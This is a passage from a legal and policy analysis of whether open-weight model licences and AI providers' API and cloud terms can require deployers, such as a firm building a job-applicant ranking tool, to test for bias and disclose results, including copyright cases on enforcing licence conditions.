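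Even where the duty applies, the results may not reach everyone they concern. The BigCode licence allows any suitable format, including the technical specifications that normally come with a commercial product. The employer would receive these, but a rejected applicant might not. The duty also may not pass to later recipients, because paragraph 5.1 lets the firm choose its own licence for the modified model as long as it keeps the use restrictions. The firm must provide a copy of the BigCode licence, but it is unclear whether that binds the next recipient to document further changes. The licence also expressly makes the use restrictions a "condition", while it words the documentation rule as something the user agrees to do. This difference can affect what a court will order.

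BigCode added some positive duties but removed the earlier BigScience licence's requirement that users make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. That requirement would have helped a licensor that had found and fixed a safety problem, but it would also have made every user responsible for keeping up with the licensor's updates.

### What Meta requires and what it recommends

Commercial firms know Meta's Llama terms better than either of these licences. The terms contain one binding duty to disclose and several recommendations to test, and the two are easy to confuse.

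The Llama 4 use policy binds the firm to disclose known dangers to end users, a rule that also appears in Meta's *use policy* for Llama 3. The end users of the applicant-ranking tool are most naturally the recruiters, so the firm could comply without telling any applicant. The policy also forbids facilitating discrimination in employment. This is broader than BigCode's ban, which covers only uses "intended to discriminate", and could apply to a firm whose tool disadvantages women by accident.

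The recommendations are in the model card, where Meta writes "should" rather than "must". According to the card, as reproduced in NVIDIA's *llama 4 scout 17b 16e instruct*, Meta tested the model's understanding of up to five images at a time, and anyone who uses more should do additional testing. This helps a firm see where Meta's own evidence ends. Reporting is also optional, as Meta asks users to "please" report violations, bugs and risky outputs.

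Together these terms favour a firm that ignores the advice to test, because it has no known dangers to disclose. Meta could remove this advantage with little redrafting by moving the sentence about testing from the model card into the policy and changing "should" to "must". It would then have to decide what counts as enough testing, which it can avoid under the present wording.

### Whether licences are becoming more permissive

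The best figures on licence adoption come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million model repositories there in 2025. They report that 12.1% used RAIL licences, counting any licence with behavioural-use clauses as RAIL, and 61.5% used open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT.

These percentages must be shares of the about 650,000 repositories that had a licence, because 61.5% of all 1.7 million would be over a million. That puts the RAIL group at nearly 79,000, less than 5% of all repositories on the site. Over a million repositories had no stated licence, though some of these models may derive from others whose terms still apply.

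The trend is less clear. The 2025 paper also reports, from the group's earlier study, that the share of models with behavioural-use clauses rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. McDuff and colleagues (2024) put the number of repositories at around 40,000 by the end of 2023. The two studies may not have counted the same things, since the earlier total includes software as well as models. If they did, the number of restricted models roughly doubled while their share fell by two fifths or more. Both counts also give a hobbyist's project the same weight as Llama, so they are a poor guide to which terms govern the models that firms use.

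Some developers have dropped behavioural-use clauses, and some have later restored them. DeepSeek released its V3 model with such clauses and then its R1 model under the MIT licence, which has none. The image model Stable Diffusion started with use restrictions, switched to an open-source licence and later went back to a RAIL licence. McDuff and colleagues attribute these changes partly to uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court. Some projects still choose RAIL terms, including Hugging Face's *Micro-World [Open RAIL-MSD]*, whose licence covers the model, source code and data.

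The leading releases of 2026 do not show a consistent move towards permissive terms. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 in August, but two months later it chose a custom licence for a much larger model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the "Muse Model License" has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Moonshot has separate agreements for large hosts of Kimi K3. Both companies were willing to impose special conditions on users, but the conditions they emphasised protect revenue.

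The safety information released with Muse Spark Open came from its developer, Meta, which tested the model against its own framework for severe risks, said it met the thresholds for release, and published results in the model card. Meta invited people to customise the model and share what they built, but did not mention any duty to share tests. Moonshot can already make large hosts negotiate, so the obstacle to a testing duty seems to be a lack of interest more than a lack of bargaining power.

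### The open-source objection

Many software developers object to any licence that controls use. The Open Source Definition, the standard by which the Open Source Initiative judges licences, does not allow a licence to discriminate against people, groups or fields of endeavour. The free-software movement insists on the freedom to run a program for any purpose. A licence that forbids military use fails both standards. BigCode acknowledges that its licence is not open source.

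Use restrictions also create practical problems. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be added to code received under version 3 of the GPL, a common open-source licence that requires people to pass on the same freedoms they received. Company lawyers have to review each unfamiliar restriction. Permissive licences tend to attract more contributors, sometimes at the expense of more restrictive rivals. Vague restrictions achieve little. The licence for JSON, a widely used data format, requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", and most users can easily persuade themselves that they comply.

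In defence of use restrictions, BigCode argues that a model's creators should do what they can to prevent harm from it, especially where they know it is unsuited to a use. Contractor and colleagues add that without restrictions, a model might not be released at all. McDuff and colleagues concede that fears about slower research and confusing terms are justified, and they defend behavioural-use clauses as an option for developers, not as something every licence should contain.

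This largely answers the objection of principle, since nobody has to use the clauses or call the result open source, but it does not address competition between models. A software firm choosing between two similar models has a reason to prefer the one without a testing duty, and many models have none. McDuff and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral's models, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi as prominent families with no behavioural-use clauses. LinkedIn built its job-fit tool on Qwen. A developer acting alone could probably impose a testing duty only if its model were clearly better than these, or if the duty were light enough that firms did not mind.

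A duty to disclose results may nonetheless be easier to reconcile with open source than a list of forbidden uses. In its comparison of licences, RAIL notes that the GNU Affero General Public License requires anyone who reuses the software to disclose source code, and the Open Source Initiative accepts that licence. The open-source community therefore already tolerates some positive duties on people who share modified work. A rule requiring everyone who shares a modified model to publish an evaluation of it, whatever the model is for, would impose a similar duty. It is uncertain whether the Open Source Initiative would approve such a rule, because running tests costs more than uploading existing code.

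The illustrative clause would fare worse, because it singles out hiring and applies even to an employer that shares nothing. A licensor who wanted to stay close to open-source norms would have to drop both features and use something like BigCode's documentation rule. That would produce test results for many more models, but few of the results would show how a tool treats job applicants.

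## Testing and disclosure duties in API and cloud contracts

Some cloud contracts already require customers to test AI that they use in hiring. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), applies its Responsible AI Policy to everyone who uses its AI services, including models that AWS hosts for other developers. Customers that use these services to make "consequential decisions", which include hiring and dismissing staff, diagnosing patients and lending money, must evaluate the risks and then reduce them through appropriate testing, human oversight and other safeguards. Customers also agree to give AWS information on request about their intended uses and their compliance.

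### How far the AWS policy goes

The policy requires testing and some private disclosure. It does not expressly require a firm to keep records, although a firm without them would struggle to show that it had complied. It also does not require the firm to publish the results, so employers and applicants would learn nothing from the tests unless the firm chose to tell them.

The AWS policy is stricter than the illustrative clause in one respect, because it requires safeguards that mitigate the risks. The clause lets a firm sell a tool that fails the firm's own tests as long as it reports the failure. Under the AWS policy, a firm that measured a large gap between men and women and did nothing about it would probably be in breach.

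The AWS policy requires "appropriate" testing, which leaves the firm to choose the method, the measure and the timing. The disclosure duty is just as loose. AWS can ask about compliance, but the firm might answer with a paragraph that describes its testing and omits the results, and the policy sets no deadline for an answer.

It is also unclear whether the duty binds the software firm. The policy's prohibitions cover customers who "facilitate or allow others to use" the services in forbidden ways. The testing requirement lacks this wording and applies only "if you use" the services to make consequential decisions. The firm could argue that it only supplies rankings, and that the employer, which has no contract with AWS, makes the decisions. AWS could reply that the tool's purpose is to choose whom to hire. Adding "facilitate or allow others to use" to the testing requirement would make clear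 that it covers the firm.

Because the policy covers other developers' models, a host can add a testing duty that the developer never asked for. The duty can apply even to open-weight models under permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, though a firm can avoid it by running the same model on its own machines. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also applies to customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, so a firm that builds its ranking tool on Claude through AWS has to comply with both companies' policies.

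### Microsoft's code and its copyright promise

Microsoft imposes a broader testing duty on its customers. Version 2.0 of its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, dated April 2025, requires them to ensure that all applications built on its AI services are "tested thoroughly, continuously" to find and mitigate undesirable behaviour. The duty applies regardless of how risky the use is, so it covers a recipe assistant as well as a ranking tool. It also clearly binds the software firm, since it applies to whoever builds the application. An earlier version, Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, required thorough testing but did not include the word "continuously".

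The code is broad but lacks detail. "Undesirable" could mean slow, rude or biased, so a firm could concentrate on the faults that annoy its paying customers. The code does not require the firm to keep the results or show them to Microsoft. The closest it comes is a rule that builders of systems that act with little or no human intervention must provide "clear documentation" of the system's capabilities and limitations. The rule does not specify who should receive the documentation, and it may not cover a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters, because such a tool may not be autonomous enough.

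Microsoft has a much more precise testing requirement for copyright. It promises to defend customers against claims that the output of certain AI services infringes intellectual property. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* says that, to keep this protection, customers of its configurable services must run tests designed to detect whether their product reproduces other people's material, for example by red teaming (deliberately trying to provoke failures). They must address any significant, continuing reproduction they find, keep a report of the results and fixes, and give it to Microsoft if a claim arises.

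Microsoft's offer to defend customers against legal claims requires them to test for a named risk using acceptable methods, keep records and disclose them to Microsoft. Microsoft has little need to search for customers who skipped the tests, because they lose the defence when they ask for it. Customers normally get six months to adopt a new requirement. A provider could use the same structure for discrimination by offering to share the cost of defending a hiring tool if its maker had tested it for bias and kept the report.

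Providers may not want to make that offer, since Microsoft's requirement reduces a cost that Microsoft has agreed to bear. The incentive may also be weaker than it looks. In *Trust but Verify Your Data in Microsoft's AI Services*, an analyst's report for business customers, Berry (2025) expects few of them to meet the conditions for protection against copyright claims. If so, many firms either do not value the protection enough to do the required work or wrongly assume that they already have it.

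OpenAI also promises to cover some copyright claims, but does not require testing. Under its *Service terms* (2026), API customers lose this protection if, among other things, they disable or ignore OpenAI's safety features. OpenAI can check this more easily than it can judge a test report, but the check provides no information about how the customer's product behaves.

### Human review in place of testing

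OpenAI and Anthropic rely mainly on human review for risky uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including employment, "without human review", but do not require testing. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, since replaced, made the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether outputs were accurate and suited its use. That wording mainly puts the blame on the customer if something goes wrong, and it would be hard to show that a customer had breached it by not running a test.

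Anthropic's policy is more specific about who must review what. It lists "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" as a high-risk use. A qualified person with authority to change each recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it. The firm must clearly tell the applicant that AI helped produce the decision, but it need not name Claude or Anthropic. If it names neither, the applicant cannot look up what the developer has published about the model.

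As written, the duties to evaluate outputs and answer questions in Anthropic's separate commercial terms are close to those in the AWS policy, but they don't tie the evaluation to the risk to the people affected. For machinery and robots, its usage policy adds that users "should assess and understand" what could go wrong, but it has no similar sentence for decisions about people.

Human review is a poor substitute for testing because it examines one case at a time. A recruiter might notice that the tool has put an obviously strong candidate at the bottom of the list, but could use it for years without discovering that it misses qualified women more often than qualified men. Finding that requires comparing many candidates whose qualifications are known. Review can still correct mistakes that no test covered, and AWS sensibly asks for both.

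The scope of these duties has also changed. In a 2025 update, Anthropic limited its high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses, so a ranking tool sold to employers could have fallen outside them. The current policy, effective from 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, applies to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation and contains no such exclusion. Anthropic brought these business customers under the rules by revising a policy on its website, and it could exclude them again the same way.

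Google's terms are harder to determine. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared five providers' terms as of November 2025. They found Google's scattered across documents, with a general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI but none clearly specific to its Gemini models. They found that all the providers except DeepSeek had requirements for high-risk uses, but that there were only a few specific clauses under each of Google's headings. They describe human review in OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for high-stakes uses, and report no duty to test at any of the five providers.

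The table compares the duties most relevant to the software firm. None of these providers requires it to publish test results.

| Provider | Uses covered | Testing | Information for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Consequential decisions, including hiring | Mandatory, but only "appropriate" testing | Intended uses and compliance, on request |
| Microsoft | All applications built on its AI services | Mandatory and continuous, with no set method | A test report, only to claim copyright protection |
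| OpenAI | High-stakes actions, including in employment | No duty; human review is mandatory | No general duty to report tests |
| Anthropic | High-risk recommendations, including ranking candidates | Human review is mandatory; the commercial terms add a general duty to evaluate outputs | Compliance, on reasonable request |
| Google | High-risk uses | None reported by Davidson and colleagues | None reported |

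### Products for children and restricted programmes

Anthropic's usage policy requires organisations whose products serve minors to follow additional guidelines, which set out safeguards rather than stricter testing duties. In the guidelines, Anthropic writes that these organisations "should implement" measures such as age verification, chosen to suit the product, but in its guidance on child safety it says it "requires" the same safeguards. A company making a homework helper would be wise to treat them as mandatory, though it could reasonably be unsure which ones it must adopt. The possible measures Anthropic names include monitoring and reporting mechanisms, but not publishing an evaluation.

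OpenAI's usage policies forbid, among other things, exposing minors to graphic self-harm or promoting unhealthy dieting to them. Its *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that teams of every size assess how people could misuse their products to abuse children. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-written safety policies for use with an open-weight model that classifies content. A developer could use these to build a decent test, but OpenAI does not require one. Microsoft's general testing duty, which mentions no age group, would require more of the homework helper than either company's rules for minors do.

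Restricted-access programmes give providers more bargaining power, because the customer wants access that is not generally available. Anthropic offers adjusted safeguards to approved customers through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. Microsoft reserves some services for customers who register and meet its criteria. OpenAI may grant a partner an exception to some restrictions after considering the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's compliance commitments.

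The published policies describe how customers gain access but do not mention a duty to report what they find afterwards. OpenAI's exceptions may come with written terms for a single partner and use, though, and those terms could easily require a test report. For instance, a security firm with relaxed safeguards could agree to tell the provider each quarter how often the model had helped with an attack it should have refused. The reports would show the provider failures that its own tests, run without the firm's tools and data, might miss.

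### Approval, monitoring and suspension

The most natural time for a provider to demand a test is during approval, because it can withhold access until the report arrives. OpenAI used to review applications built on its models. According to its policy changelog, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022. In November it dropped the requirement to register applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. OpenAI now requires approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses, and for businesses that give others direct access to its models. An application that only builds OpenAI's models into its features does not need approval, so the ranking tool would go live without anyone at OpenAI reviewing it first.

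Reviewing every application would be slow, and most carry little risk. It would take less work to require customers to register only listed uses, with a test report attached. One way to enforce this is a rule like the one in Microsoft's earlier code, which limited customers to the uses they had identified to Microsoft when they asked for access. A firm approved to summarise job descriptions would have had to go back to Microsoft before it started ranking applicants.

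Monitoring can reveal some undeclared uses. When the software firm sends a résumé to an API and asks for a score, the provider can in principle tell that someone is screening candidates. It can't see the recruiter's cut-off, who gets an interview, or the other models and filters in the product. It also can't easily tell whether a batch of similar résumés is a bias test or an unusually uniform group of applicants. The provider might therefore be able to use traffic to identify which customers ought to have a test report, but it would still have to ask them for the report.

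Information requests are therefore more useful than monitoring for this purpose, and audits could check the answers. Software companies have long experience of both. Microsoft's terms for US federal buyers allow it to verify, at its own expense and through an independent auditor, that customers comply with the terms for using and distributing its products. Customers must keep the necessary records. This audit right does not cover how an AI system treats people. A provider could adapt it to bias tests, although the auditor would need different skills.

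Suspension is a better remedy for a missing test than for most other breaches. It is fairly easy to establish whether a firm has produced a report by the deadline, which reduces the risk of the kind of mistaken suspension Anthropic had to reverse in April 2026. The firm can also end the suspension by doing the test. The May 2025 OpenAI agreement broadly followed this pattern. OpenAI could suspend a customer that violated the agreement or its policies, would normally try to give notice first, and would make reasonable efforts to restore access promptly once the customer had fixed the problem.

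Some contracts allow sanctions short of cutting off a customer. Anthropic's policy allows it to warn a customer or slow its access first. Under the OpenAI agreement, if someone using the customer's application broke the rules, OpenAI could ask the customer to suspend that user's account, and could suspend it directly if the customer did not. OpenAI could therefore have stopped one employer's recruiters from using the ranking tool without affecting other employers.

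A provider may be reluctant to use these powers over a missing test, because each suspension costs it revenue and the customer may move to a competitor that asks for less. The provider may also have little to lose from a biased hiring tool. Under the same OpenAI agreement, the customer had to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brought a claim related to the customer's application. If a rejected applicant had sued OpenAI, the software firm would have had to cover those costs. A provider with that protection has less financial reason to ask how well the tool works, and reading a damning report might make its legal position worse.

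In healthcare, providers' commercial interests can conflict with their cautious terms. Davidson and colleagues point out that OpenAI stated in its terms that its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, yet reported when announcing ChatGPT Health in January 2026 that over 230 million people asked ChatGPT health questions every week. Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare the same month, in a field that its policy treats as high-risk. OpenAI's November 2026 service terms still contain the statement about diagnosis and treatment, a few sections after special terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare. These companies can reasonably sell to hospitals while asking doctors to check the results, but a provider trying to win hospital customers will probably hesitate to suspend one over a late evaluation.

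### Who benefits from standard terms

Providers can write a testing duty into their terms. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined 86 widely available generative AI tools and found that all of them had online terms. The overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change the terms at any time. Whether a particular change binds a customer depends on the law of online contracts.

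Providers have mostly used their terms to protect themselves. Under virtually all the terms, users who break certain promises about copyright, even unknowingly, may have to compensate the provider. A substantial majority strictly cap damages and require users to bring disputes in the provider's home jurisdiction. Arbitration, a private process that replaces a lawsuit, is mandatory in 51% of the terms, compared with 66% in an earlier study of online businesses generally. Newman and Sawicki concentrate on the terms ordinary users accept, and a large company may negotiate better ones for its API contract.

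Testing duties depend heavily on vague words, so it matters whether disputes over them go to court or to arbitration. If AWS and a customer went to court over what counts as "appropriate" testing for a hiring tool, the judgment could guide every other customer, whereas an arbitrator's decision would usually stay private. The May 2025 OpenAI agreement sent disputes to arbitration, so even vigorous enforcement might do little to clarify its terms for anyone else.

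Standard terms may also fail to reach the people who would run the tests. Newman and Sawicki cite an earlier study in which 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the terms. Businesses presumably open them more often, especially those with lawyers, but the engineers who build a ranking tool may never read the AWS policy. A prompt in the developer dashboard asking for the date and results of the last bias test would be harder to overlook than a sentence in a linked document. Some large buyers, notably governments, can refuse a provider's terms altogether.

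### Terms that restrict testing and publication

Some contracts discourage the disclosure that a testing duty would require. Bans on publishing performance tests are called "DeWitt clauses", after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 1983 he and two colleagues published a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle responded by forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its permission, and other database companies copied the clause.

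The best-known legal challenge, *People v. Network Associates*, reached a New York trial court in 2003. Network Associates, which sold McAfee security software, told customers that they could not publish reviews or disclose benchmark results without its consent. The state's attorney general sued after the company invoked the restriction against a magazine that had reviewed its firewall software. The court found the clause deceptive because the words "rules and regulations" could lead customers to think that a law outside the contract forbade them to publish, and it ordered the company to stop using the clause.

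The decision is a limited precedent for AI testers because it came from a trial court and rested on the clause's misleading wording. A company that openly presented the ban as its own contract term could therefore try to distinguish the case. But the decision shows that a public authority can challenge such a clause under consumer-protection law before a tester breaches it and is sued.

Current AI terms range from permitting testing to banning it. An undated copy of xAI's customer terms forbids using tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" its services. This goes further than a DeWitt clause because it restricts running the test as well as publishing the result. Read literally, the clause could stop the software firm from using automated tests to compare how an xAI model scores men and women.

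OpenAI's current position is less clear. Its usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it, but elsewhere allow "model evaluation and benchmarking" within limits meant to stop customers from training rival models. A firm that measures its own ranking tool is probably safe, but a journalist who opens an account to look for bias in the underlying model has more reason to worry, especially if the test involves bypassing a safeguard.

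A contract that permits testing may still restrict what the customer can publish. Microsoft's code lets customers generate otherwise forbidden content to evaluate its generative AI services, within its rules on penetration testing, but they may use any harmful content that results only for internal evaluation and reporting. The firm might still publish the rate at which a model produced abusive comments about applicants, but not the comments themselves. The May 2025 OpenAI agreement had a more general restriction, which barred each party from making a public statement about their relationship without the other's written permission. A report stating that a ranking tool ran on an OpenAI model could have needed OpenAI's consent, even if the results were favourable.

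Some cloud terms offer a compromise. AWS's general service terms have long allowed customers to benchmark its services and publish the results if they disclose everything needed to replicate the test and let AWS benchmark their own products in return. Google Cloud has used a similar clause. The replication rule makes misleading comparisons harder to publish. The right to test in return may deter competitors, but it doesn't affect university researchers who have no product to test.

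A rule that test reports must allow full replication may be too strict for a hiring tool, because anyone repeating the test exactly would need the same résumés and questions. The illustrative clause allows a report to omit personal data and unpublished questions, so a firm that followed it could breach the replication rule. A better exception would let the firm publish its method and results in full but give the confidential material only to an independent reviewer.

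These conflicts become more likely when a product uses several models, as LinkedIn's job-fit tool did during its development. One developer's licence might require the software firm to publish how the whole tool performs, while another developer's API contract forbids the firm to benchmark that developer's model. The firm could comply with both only by getting permission or replacing a model. Abraham and Bucknall's findings on API providers' benchmarking terms suggest that this would happen fairly often. A developer that permits tests of its own model can't waive another provider's ban.

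## When a licence or contract binds the deployer

A developer can write a testing duty into a licence or an API contract, but the duty has little effect unless a court would enforce it against the software firm. As of 2026, no court appears to have decided this for an AI model licence. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) reports that model developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or an injunction over a breach of their terms. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older, mostly American cases about software, websites and databases.

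Under those cases, the outcome depends on whether the firm agreed to the terms, how the developer worded the disclosure duty, whether the developer owns copyright in the model's weights, and whether US copyright law overrides a claim based only on contract.

### How a firm comes to agree

The easiest case is "clickwrap", where a user must actively accept the terms before going further. US courts generally enforce such terms, and Henderson and Lemley note that the official download pages for Meta's Llama and Stability AI's image models use them. If an engineer at the software firm clicks "accept" on a page that contains the illustrative clause, the firm has very probably agreed to it, even if nobody there read it. The firm could argue that the engineer had no authority to bind it, but this would be hard to maintain after it had built a product on the model.

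A notice on a web page is weaker than clickwrap. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, treated "browsewrap" terms as unenforceable. These are posted on a site and supposedly bind anyone who uses it. The court placed "sign-in wrap" terms, where a notice near a button tells the user that continuing means accepting them, between browsewrap and clickwrap. Most courts want a conspicuous link and reasonable notice, which Henderson and Lemley consider a low bar. An API provider can easily meet it because its customers have to open an account anyway.

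The licence for an open-weight model is often a text file in the same folder as the weights, so a firm may never click to accept it. Even where a licence counts use as acceptance, as Llama 3.2's does, the developer would need to show that the firm knew or should have known about the terms. A firm that displays "Built with Llama" on its website would struggle to deny this.

The main problem is that people regularly upload copies of models with the licence altered or missing. Suppose the software firm downloads such a copy from a stranger's page that does not mention testing. The firm has made no agreement with the developer, and a contract generally binds only the people who made it. The stranger may have broken an agreement by leaving out the licence, but suing the stranger would not produce a test report for the ranking tool.

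Copyright in the model's weights would close this gap if the developer owned it, because anyone who copies a protected work needs permission, whether or not they have seen the owner's terms. The firm would have to rely on the developer's licence, including the testing duty, or admit that it had no permission. For a model that people pass around freely, copyright in the weights therefore matters more than the design of the download page.

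Agreement is easier to establish further down the chain. An employer normally signs a contract with the software firm, and that contract would bind the employer to the duties that paragraph 7 of the illustrative clause requires the firm to pass on. If the firm leaves those duties out of the contract, the developer has a contract claim against the firm but not against the employer.

### Model trains and a duty to disclose changes

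A copyright licence can contain conditions and covenants. The permission to copy depends on meeting the conditions, so someone who ignores one may be copying without permission. A covenant is a promise, and breaking it gives the licensor only a contract claim. Copyright claims offer stronger remedies and can be brought against people who never dealt with the licensor, so a developer would much prefer the testing duty in its licence to be a condition.

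The leading case on open licences is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). According to Judge Hochberg's opinion, Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project that gave away DecoderPro, a program for configuring the chips that control model trains. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program that contained files from DecoderPro but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of how the company had changed the files, all of which Jacobsen's licence required.

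The trial court refused a preliminary injunction because it considered the licence so broad that Katzer's company could at most have broken a contract. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mainly hears patent cases, heard the case because the dispute also involved patents. It applied Ninth Circuit copyright law and disagreed with the trial court. The licence allowed people to modify and distribute the files "provided that" they met its terms, and under California contract law those words usually create a condition. The appeals court sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider the injunction.

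Two parts of the court's reasoning help a developer that wants test results. Katzer's company argued that Jacobsen had no economic rights to protect because the software was free. The court answered that a licensor may ask for disclosure instead of money, and that this choice deserves "no less legal recognition". This answer also helps show that a contract was formed, since a US contract normally requires each side to give something in return. The court also explained that when others revealed their changes, Jacobsen learned how people used his software and could improve later versions. A developer could say much the same about reports on how its model ranks job applicants.

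However, Jacobsen's licence let people keep their changes private if they used the modified software only within their own organisation. The case therefore offers little guidance on an employer that fine-tunes a model for its own recruiters.

### Why a ban on game bots was only a promise

Two years later, in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit limited what a licensor can turn into a condition. Michael Donnelly had written Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft. His company, MDY, sold about 120,000 Glider licences. Blizzard's terms forbade such bots, and Blizzard argued that players who used Glider infringed its copyright and that MDY helped them do so.

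Whenever someone plays the game, their computer copies the game's software into temporary memory. Blizzard's licence permitted this copying, so if the ban on bots was a condition of that permission, a player who used Glider was copying without permission. The trial court accepted this argument and entered judgment for $6.5 million, which also covered Blizzard's other claims.

The Ninth Circuit rejected the copyright claim. The terms did not make permission to play conditional on avoiding bots, and under Delaware law, which governed the contract, courts read ambiguous terms as covenants where they can. The court also required a link, or "nexus", between a condition and one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the rights to copy a work, distribute it or make new works based on it. Better wording would therefore not have won Blizzard the claim, because Glider did not copy or alter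 the game. If copying into memory were enough, the court reasoned, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement.

The opinion repeats an earlier case's example of a licence that allows someone to make one copy of a book but forbids them to read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but reading the last ten pages would only breach the contract, because copyright does not include a right to control reading.

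The court still upheld a separate claim that MDY had sold a tool for bypassing Blizzard's technical protections. It sent back for trial the question of whether MDY had wrongfully interfered with Blizzard's contracts with players.

### Which testing duties could be conditions

If the developer owns copyright in the weights, a duty tied to distributing a modified model would have a good chance of being a condition. Distribution and modification are both exclusive rights, and a report on how the modified model behaves resembles the description of changes in *Jacobsen*. But the duty would also have to be worded as a condition. The illustrative clause mostly lists things the supplier "must" do, which sounds like a series of promises. A safer version would permit the supplier to distribute a modified model "provided that" it has published a current test report.

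A duty to publish tests is much harder to enforce through copyright when the deployer only uses the model privately. Suppose an employer fine-tunes the model for hiring, tests it once and then runs it for three years without the annual retest the licence requires. It has not distributed anything, and the only new copies are the ones in its computers' memory. Skipping the retest looks like a breach of contract rather than copyright infringement. The developer would have a better argument if it attached the duty to the fine-tuning, which creates a modified version, and permitted private modification only if the employer publishes a report before using the result. Even then, a court might see the report as a rule about hiring that has little to do with modifying software.

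| Duty to test and publish | Exclusive right involved | Likely status, if the weights are protected |
|---|---|---|
| Before distributing a modified model | Distribution and modification | Condition, if the licence words it as one |
| Before using a privately modified model | Modification, at an earlier stage | Arguable |
| Every year while the tool runs | Only copying into memory | Covenant |
| Before using a model through an API | None, since the customer receives no copy of the weights | Covenant |

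The developer might try to get round this by arguing that an overdue test report is like an overdue payment, since *Jacobsen* treated disclosure as a substitute for a fee. Judge Callahan suggests in a footnote that someone who keeps using a work without paying for it may infringe copyright, even though payment itself is not connected to an exclusive right. But the argument is risky because the footnote treats payment as a special case, on the ground that it is bound up with all commercial copyright licences, and bias tests are not.

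A firm that sells only a modified model's rankings arguably distributes no copy of the weights, so a disclosure duty triggered by distribution may not bind it. BigCode's licence counts hosted access as sharing, but a licence cannot expand the rights that copyright law grants. A developer that wants its licence to cover hosted tools should attach the duty to modifying the model instead.

Many of the use restrictions that BigCode's licence labels a condition govern behaviour that involves no exclusive right, as the ban on bots did, so the label is less useful there. The licence's documentation rule is a much better candidate for a condition, and a developer adapting the licence could make it one by adding "provided that".

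### The argument that nobody owns the weights

All of this assumes that the developer has a copyright to license. Henderson and Lemley think it probably does not, at least in the weights. They start from the rule that US copyright protects only works with a human author. In its 2023 guidance, the US Copyright Office said that a person must have exercised creative control over a work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. The Office compared someone who prompts an AI system to a client who tells a commissioned artist what to depict but leaves the artist to decide how.

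Henderson and Lemley then apply this reasoning to training. People choose the data and the method, but an algorithm sets a model's billions of weights by repeatedly adjusting them to fit the data. They consider people's control over the weights at least as abstract as a prompt writer's control over a picture. They argue that if writing a prompt does not make someone the author of a picture, choosing training data does not make a developer the author of the weights.

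Even if the weights had a human author, copyright might not cover them, because US copyright does not protect procedures, systems or methods of operation. The weights determine how a computer turns an input into an output, so they may be purely functional. One counterexample is object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, which copyright does protect although people can't readily read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is usually a translation of source code that a person wrote, whereas the weights are not derived from human-written text in the same way.

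They also doubt that the developer can rely on copyright in another part of the package. The developer might claim copyright in its selection of training data, but taking nearly everything available on the internet involves little creativity, and protection for a collection would not normally extend to a model trained on it. The software that runs the model is probably protected, but a firm can usually load the same weights with someone else's software.

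### Replies to the argument

The claim about authorship is the most open to challenge. Hedrick, writing about computer-generated works in general, argues that a person should not lose their claim to authorship because an algorithm stands between them and the result. People write the algorithm, decide what kind of output they want and set its objectives. A developer's engineers do all of this, often over many months and with far more effort than a typical prompt takes.

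Recent US decisions do not rule out this reply. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*), leaving in place the rule against registering purely AI-generated works. But that case concerned a picture said to have been made without human creative contribution, and no developer would say that of its model. Guan (2026), in *Reconstructing Originality in Human–AI Collaboration under US Copyright Law*, regards the need for a human author as settled but finds no workable test for the common cases in which people guide, edit or select what a machine produces. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) likewise treats as an open question whether choosing data, algorithms and parameters makes someone the author of the weights.

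However, effort alone will not be enough. In *Can you own the goose that lays golden eggs?*, the law firm HWL Ebsworth discusses an Australian case about telephone directories compiled by computer programs. The people involved had not guided the form the directories took, so their work did not count towards originality. The firm accepts that training a model takes some intellectual effort, such as choosing its overall structure and settings, but thinks the people who train models do not guide the form of the result either. Australian law does not bind a US court, but the reasoning closely matches Henderson and Lemley's.

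A developer can answer the claim about function without owning what its model can do. It only needs to stop people copying the file without permission, and the software firm copies the whole file before it starts fine-tuning. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that most cases denying protection to functional parts of software involved someone who copied those parts and wrote the rest afresh. This difference also weakens an objection in Wolters Kluwer's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie* that treating a model as a computer program would still leave its most valuable feature, its functionality, unprotected. A rival could then build a model that does the same job, but a firm that copied the original exactly would still need permission.

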